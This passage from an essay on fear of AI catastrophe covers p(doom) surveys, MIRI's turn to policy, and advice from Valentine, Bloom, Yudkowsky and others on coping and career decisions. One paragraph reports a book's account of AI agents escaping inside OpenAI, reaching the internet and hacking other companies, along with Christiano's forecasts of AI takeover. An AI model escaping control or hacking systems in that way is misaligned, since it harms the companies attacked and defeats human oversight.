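Yudkowsky's advice assumes that survival is nearly impossible, and few people in the field appear to agree. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the most pessimistic answer was 95%. Even at 95%, one more bit, which doubles the odds of survival, would add about 4.5 percentage points to the chance of survival. At the median it would add 10.7, over a hundred times as much as at the bottom of Yudkowsky's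 curve.

The organisers invited people who already took these risks seriously, which probably pushed the figures up. But critics complained that the survey left out much of the field, and the groups they wanted represented included MIRI's circle, one of the gloomiest. The question also wasn't limited to AI or to extinction. One respondent thought extinction was less than 10% likely but permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility.

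Some researchers have become more hopeful. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He had found current models better aligned than he expected, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. In the same article, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, warned that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the risk depended a great deal on how hard people try, and could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

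The news got worse later in the year. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* how AI agents got loose inside OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked other companies. In November, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, began a lecture in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano meant AI systems would be in charge and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

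Christiano told Patel (2026), in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of AI takeover over the next year is nearer to 10% than to 1%, and that the chance of superintelligence within a year is perhaps one in three if development doesn't slow. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his three-year estimate, which applies if AI companies take no proactive steps. Soares is gloomier. He told Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, that humanity probably doesn't have ten years left.

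These figures describe different events over different periods, so averaging them would be meaningless. But a 50% risk is frightening, not hopeless. By Yudkowsky's own reasoning, effort matters most at 50%, where the curve is steepest. A risk that high does change which work is worth doing. If there is only an even chance of getting through the next three years, a five-year doctorate is a better choice for a newcomer than a job that starts now only if it would make their work at least twice as useful.

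Many people who feel hopeless at a p(doom) of 25% may really be reacting to how small their own part is. Suppose the field's roughly 1,100 full-time workers together doubled the odds of survival, raising the probability from 75% to 85.7%. Split equally, that is about 0.01 percentage points each. Nobody could notice such a difference, and people who judge themselves by whether they personally will save the world are bound to feel useless. Yet a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving eight billion people equals 800,000 lives saved on average. The doubling is an invented figure and the true effect could be far smaller, but it would have to be thousands of times smaller before the work looked futile. Readers prone to guilt may find this calculation distressing, especially late at night.

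### What MIRI did next

In 2020, MIRI said that the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed. In 2023 it turned to policy and public communication, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) explained that after ChatGPT's release, the public and policymakers had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. For example, Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it thought everything else was even less likely to, and it found the situation "a little less bleak" than a year earlier. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed and argued that MIRI's main strength in the longer run was research.

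MIRI's view of the danger hardly softened. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expected superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction, but argued that sufficiently aggressive policy could prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a bestseller that September. By autumn 2026, MIRI was also publishing memos for policymakers and running an AI news channel. In November it launched an advertising campaign, with plans to show a video in cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) liked the idea but complained that the video tells people extinction would be bad, which they already know, without explaining why superintelligence would cause it.

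There is still no agreement of the kind MIRI wants. But in his 2022 post, Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would listen to the warnings in the end, and denied that getting people to listen was the main problem. About a year later, his own institute was surprised by how many people did listen, and reorganised itself around them. Collman's warning evidently applies to pessimists too, since Yudkowsky had thought about the problem for some twenty years and still underrated one of the outs. MIRI could act on the surprise because it had kept working and was willing to change its mind. Yudkowsky's colleague recommended preparing for such surprises by deciding what evidence would be a reason for hope. Someone who feels sure that nothing can work could write down a few developments that would give them hope, and check the list every few months.

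## Fear, acceptance and decisions made in alarm

Much of the argument about fear in AI safety comes from confusing a belief about risk with the body's alarm response. Two people can both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% while only one of them lies awake with a pounding heart. Evidence can show that their estimate is too high or too low, but the pounding heart is a bodily state that prepares a person to fight or run.

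### "Here's the exit"

The most disputed post on this fear appeared on LessWrong on 21 November 2022, seven months after Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post. Its writer, who goes by Valentine, had been involved with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning. In 2015 and 2016 he was so caught up in the coming apocalypse that even how CFAR handled the rubbish at its workshops seemed to affect humanity's survival. He found this thrilling, but then became severely depressed and came close to suicide. He wrote the post as talk of doom grew on LessWrong, to offer a way out to anyone who wanted one.

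His argument, put together from the post and his replies to readers, goes roughly like this:

1. The body's emergency response suits dangers that a person must act on within minutes. AI isn't that kind of danger, so someone whose body is on alert about it is not perceiving reality accurately.
2. What really drives the alarm is an inner pain that the person finds unbearable and has learned to avoid.
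3. Thinking about AI helps them avoid it. They take every flicker of the pain to be about AI, and they forecast and strategise so as not to feel it.
4. This is an addiction. A drinker numbs a feeling without dealing with its cause, the feeling returns, and he drinks again. Valentine means the comparison literally, and warns that the pain gets worse when people stop.
5. Work done in this state is at least partly a way of avoiding the pain, though the person doing it can't tell. It also alarms other people, who then act from alarm themselves. Valentine thinks it makes the danger worse.
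6. So people should get "sober" before they try to help.

To get sober, they have to feel the terror in their bodies, a little at a time. When thoughts about AI come up, Valentine suggests pausing for a breath, noticing one's feet and any other bodily sensations, and then carrying on with the day. He stresses doing this kindly. He also says repeatedly that AI risk is real and that the standard arguments for it may be perfectly correct.

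The first step contains the best idea in the post, but it claims too much. One reader imagined being locked in a room, a few days from dying of thirst, with a five-digit combination lock on the door. Trying every combination at one per second would take about 28 hours. No single minute matters much, but the prisoner is right to think he is in mortal danger and should start now. Another reader replied that a racing heart still wouldn't help the prisoner try the combinations. That seems right, but it shows only that alarm is a poor response to the danger, not that the prisoner is wrong about the danger.

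The second step is a guess about other people's minds. Some readers recognised themselves in it, and one said the advice would have helped them a great deal. Others said they felt nothing of the kind and still expected AI to wipe out humanity. One had been terrified of death since the age of five, long before hearing of AI, and had found nothing epic or thrilling about it. Valentine left little room for such people, writing that even the need to ask "what about the real AI problem?" comes from the addiction. A critic pointed out that the same reasoning could be used to dismiss a Red Sox fan's love of baseball. The post can also cause the state it describes. One reader who liked the general approach stopped partway because it left them feeling awful and helpless.

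### Where a fear comes from

Near the end, Valentine tells his readers that AI looks so threatening because they are clever and are projecting their "inner hell" onto the world. This goes beyond explaining their fear and dismisses the danger itself. A researcher's terror may well have begun in her childhood, but that has no bearing on whether a company will lose control of its models.

The origin of a fear matters if the fear also shapes the estimate of risk. A researcher could write down her p(doom) on several bad nights and several good mornings, without looking at her earlier answers. If her answers swing between 20% and 70% when nothing has happened in between, her mood is affecting them. Her friends should then give her number less weight, and she should return to the arguments, which are as strong as they were before. Correcting for mood could raise or lower her estimate, since frightened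 people also avoid thinking about a risk and so underestimate it.

### Working while afraid

In the most useful reply to Valentine, the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that decisions driven by deep fear often turn out badly, and that paying attention to the body helps. But he objected to treating getting sober and staying drunk as the only options. He thought people can do good work while they gradually learn to handle their fear, and he expected that almost all the important work in history was done by people partway through that process. He also thought that "process the trauma first" can take over someone's life just as "save the world first" can. Another reader had watched this happen to several friends.

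Valentine answered that he didn't expect anyone to heal completely before working on AI. He thought they only had to see through this particular illusion, or at least learn to notice the fear and reliably stop it from steering them. Without that, he saw "basically no point" in their working on AI risk. Ngo rejected this version too because he thought it was still all-or-nothing.

Ngo and Valentine disagree less than they seem to, because much of what Ngo recommends is noticing when fear is driving decisions. They still disagree about whether a person has to wait. Valentine offers little evidence for waiting beyond his own recovery, and many frightened people in history have been useful. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours about his grandfather, who had good reason to think the Nazis might take over the world and went to fight them.

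The survey respondents whose anxiety fell once they started working also seem to count against Valentine, but his answer is that a drink relieves distress too. Someone could check whether work is only relieving her distress by taking a week off. If she is calm while working and frantic by the second day off, he may be right about her. One of his readers proposed a proper test, in which one group would tackle a research problem in "doom mode" and another in "sober mode", but nobody seems to have run it.

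### How bad one ought to feel

Ruben Bloom, who helps run LessWrong, thinks catastrophe is about 90–95% likely. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), he compares this to loving someone who is terminally ill, except that everyone is ill, including his baby daughter. He recommends acceptance, an idea he adapted from acceptance and commitment therapy and related treatments. It means letting an unpleasant emotion be present without fighting it, while still trying to change the facts that cause it. He finds that the dread fades sooner when he doesn't struggle against it. He still enjoys good meals and time with his daughter, though sometimes a little less because doom is on his mind.

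Bloom says people may make themselves feel better by correcting a false belief or improving the situation, but not by talking themselves into hope or filling their attention with distractions so that they live as though they didn't believe in the danger. He doesn't really mean to rule out a good night's sleep, though it often leaves people less afraid without changing their beliefs or the world. He approves of keeping a gratitude journal, and the distractions he objects to are those that make people worse at dealing with the problem. By that standard, an evening of television is acceptable if it helps someone work the next day.

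Bloom is less convincing when he calls himself a "Looker". Most people spend almost no time looking at the danger, so he chooses to err by looking too much, which he admits may hurt him. But his extra hours of dread don't make anyone else look. One commenter thought this sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder, with mental rituals to keep p(doom) high for as many hours a day as possible. They suggested spending a few minutes in private imagining that the risk is close to zero, to practice tolerating the thought. Bloom himself recommends exposure and response prevention, a standard OCD treatment, to people who can't think about anything but doom.

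In *Replacing Guilt*, Soares advises people to "detach the grim-o-meter", meaning that they shouldn't set their mood by the state of the world. The world will contain terrible things for as long as anyone now working on AI is alive, so a mood that tracked it would be grim every day and would no longer be informative. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, gave similar advice after "death with dignity". *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022), a collection of such advice, quotes him asking for the "ideal-agency theorem which says I must be downtrodden and glum". It contrasts his view with an older essay by Yudkowsky, who wrote that he doesn't flee his sadness when something terrible happens, because feeling it is rational.

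It can be rational to feel sad about something terrible, but that doesn't oblige anyone to feel sad about it all day. Greenberg pointed out that even grief comes in waves. A few days after a death, a bereaved person may eat breakfast without thinking of it and be overwhelmed again by the afternoon, and nobody takes the calm morning as a sign that they didn't love the person who died.

Greenberg also described a thought experiment by David Burns, a psychiatrist who helped popularise CBT, in which you choose where to set a magic dial that controls how much fear you feel. Burns found that patients often resisted treatment because they thought the therapist wanted to reduce their fear to zero, which seemed wrong to them. Rodriguez had just said that constant fear felt proportionate to the truth, but when Greenberg asked her about the dial, she said at once that she would turn it far down, though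 not to zero. The exercise can show people that they don't endorse as much fear as they have been defending, though it can't make them calmer by itself.

Yudkowsky published his own methods late in 2025. In Yudkowsky's *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* there are three:

- He finds the character driven mad by approaching doom a boring cliché, and as a writer he declines to play it.
- He remembers that the end of the world isn't about him. Someone who makes a drama of their despair, or of their guilt, has found a way to remain the subject of the story.
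- He decides to stay sane. In practice, he avoids rehearsing a future in which he falls apart, because he thinks people partly do what they expect themselves to do.

He doubted that these would work for almost anyone else, hence the title. He was talking about what people do after they feel pain, and didn't claim to remove the pain itself. A hand on a hot stove hurts no matter what the person expects, and he thinks some suffering may be just as direct. He also didn't think that clear thinking can fix a chemical problem in the brain, and would sooner turn to medication for that.

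The reader who had asked for the post said that versions of "have you considered just not doing that?" had helped him to be less melodramatic. Another reader, Kaj Sotala, thought the post left out the hard part, which is that staying sane also requires knowing what to do. He said that someone whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on the world may have no idea what a sane response would be if the world is ending. Yudkowsky replied that "stay still, die quietly" already beats going crazy, and that people can replace it when they think of something better. This isn't bad advice for the next hour, but it is useless as a way to spend the next three years.

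### Why checking the news doesn't help

People who are afraid of AI often follow every model release and new forecast. They may think that facing the danger will toughen them, since exposure usually reduces fear. But Greenberg has a friend who flies regularly and is still terrified of flying. Before each trip, the friend checks the weather constantly, and he cancels if it looks doubtful. He learns only that flying is safe if he watches the forecast and the weather is perfect, so he has to watch it again next time.

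Rodriguez raised the objection that flying really is safe and AI may not be, but answered that reading every update doesn't make anyone safer. Although a worker who stops checking can't expect to learn that AI is harmless, she can learn that looking away for a day doesn't cause a disaster. Constant checking keeps her from finding this out. Greenberg guessed that at least 97% of the time, people who open an alarming article are only being reminded of a danger they already knew about.

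For general news, he subscribes to a service that sends him one story a day, and often he doesn't think even that one is worth reading. People who work on AI need more than this, so he suggests they choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. They need to be confident that these sources will cover anything important, or they will keep checking for news. A policy researcher might read two newsletters on weekday mornings and ask a colleague to phone about anything urgent.

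She will also need something else to do at ten in the evening. People often scroll because they want to rest, and Greenberg thinks it is a mistake to try to replace scrolling with something virtuous, such as more work. A walk or a call to a friend meets the same need, and people are more likely to be glad of it afterwards.

### Resigning next week

*AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) reports that more people are bringing anxiety about AI to their therapists. Some of them will want to change careers. Suppose a security engineer with ten years' experience, a husband and a mortgage reads on a Sunday night that AI may take over within three years, and by midnight she has drafted a resignation letter.

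She may be right to change her mind about the danger, but it's hard to see what she would gain by resigning this week. Suppose she would lose five weeks of useful work by waiting, and six months (26 weeks) by making a bad move. Waiting is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a bad move by at least about 19 percentage points (5 divided by 26). Shorter timelines don't change this calculation much, because they raise the value of the lost weeks and the lost months in the same proportion.

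Bloom gave similar advice in April 2022, when Yudkowsky's post and a run of impressive AI results had led people to call for "fire alarms" and to decide immediately to enter the field. In *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (Bloom, 2022), he told them to form their own view of the danger before adopting someone else's, and to be patient about contributing. He argued that if a bold new plan was needed now, it had probably been needed two weeks earlier too. He also warned against acting alone, because when many people separately consider a risky step, the one who most underestimates its dangers is the most likely to take it. He reassured readers that powerful AI probably wouldn't arrive that week or even that year. The reassurance about the week still holds, but the one about the year is weaker now that Christiano gives superintelligence perhaps a one in three chance of arriving within a year.

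Alarm also affects which work people choose. A campaigner for PauseAI US, which wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, has watched frightened newcomers lose patience with protests, which start small and take a lot of cooperation. They would rather make a viral video because they could do it alone in a few days, though it will probably achieve very little. The engineer may likewise prefer resigning to a month of phone calls because resigning feels like doing something.

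Still, doing something often relieves dread. Behavioural activation helps depressed people return to activities they value, because feeling low keeps them at home and staying at home makes them feel lower. They usually enjoy the activities more than they predicted. Greenberg compared this treatment to finding a problem and working on it. But dinner with friends is a valued activity too, so the treatment gives the engineer no particular reason to quit her job.

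Very small steps may also fail to help. Starting in March 2023, a PauseAI volunteer in Arizona spent about a year donating, helping with projects and campaigning online, but kept growing more anxious. That changed after the volunteer founded a local group and began handing out flyers, despite severe social anxiety. Almost everyone was nice, and a state representative drafted a bill on AI transparency after one meeting. The volunteer still gets anxious, but now about giving presentations rather than the end of the world. Founding the group was frightening and took commitment, but anyone who does the same can stop if it goes badly.

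An account posted on the EA Forum in August 2026 describes a bigger step. Its writer spent the summer in the Generator Residency at Constellation, where one resident arrived well connected and fairly sure they would make a major life change to work in AI safety. The resident burned out quickly, moved back towards a conventional career, and even cut down on the AI safety work they had been doing before. The hours alone didn't seem to explain the burnout. The resident already had trouble separating work from life, and people in the Bay Area scene talked about AI at lunch, at home and at parties.

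This is one case, told by an observer, so it can't show how often such moves fail. The residency was at least reversible, but it tested the work, the city and the social life at once, so a bad result is weak evidence about which of them was the problem. The engineer would learn more by trying the work first, from home and among her old friends.

The same writer says someone in mid-career could lose status, a professional network, close friends, a city they like, and perhaps a partner's or children's settled life. Besides being convinced that AI is dangerous, they need a role that uses what they spent ten years learning. People from well-run companies may also notice poor management in AI safety. The writer had heard residents complain of unclear expectations and dropped tasks.

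Some of these losses would hurt even if the forecast proved right. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, argues that there is no good way to gain much in a world where life ends soon by giving up a lot in a world where it goes on. People would have to face debts and other postponed problems even on the most extreme timelines he had seen. People who have left themselves no way back will also find it harder to admit that they were wrong.

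So on Monday the engineer should go to work. That week she can write down what she believes about AI and what Sunday's article changed, and tell her husband before she tells her manager. Over the next month she could speak to three people who have done the job she has in mind, including one who left it, and spend her Saturdays on a small security project that an AI safety group wants. She can apply for jobs while she still has a salary, and ask whether her employer would give her unpaid leave.

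She should also set a date for deciding, perhaps six weeks away. Without one, caution can become another way to avoid the subject. If an organisation offers her a suitable job in the second week and wants an answer by Friday, she can take it even if she is still afraid, as long as she and her husband can afford it.
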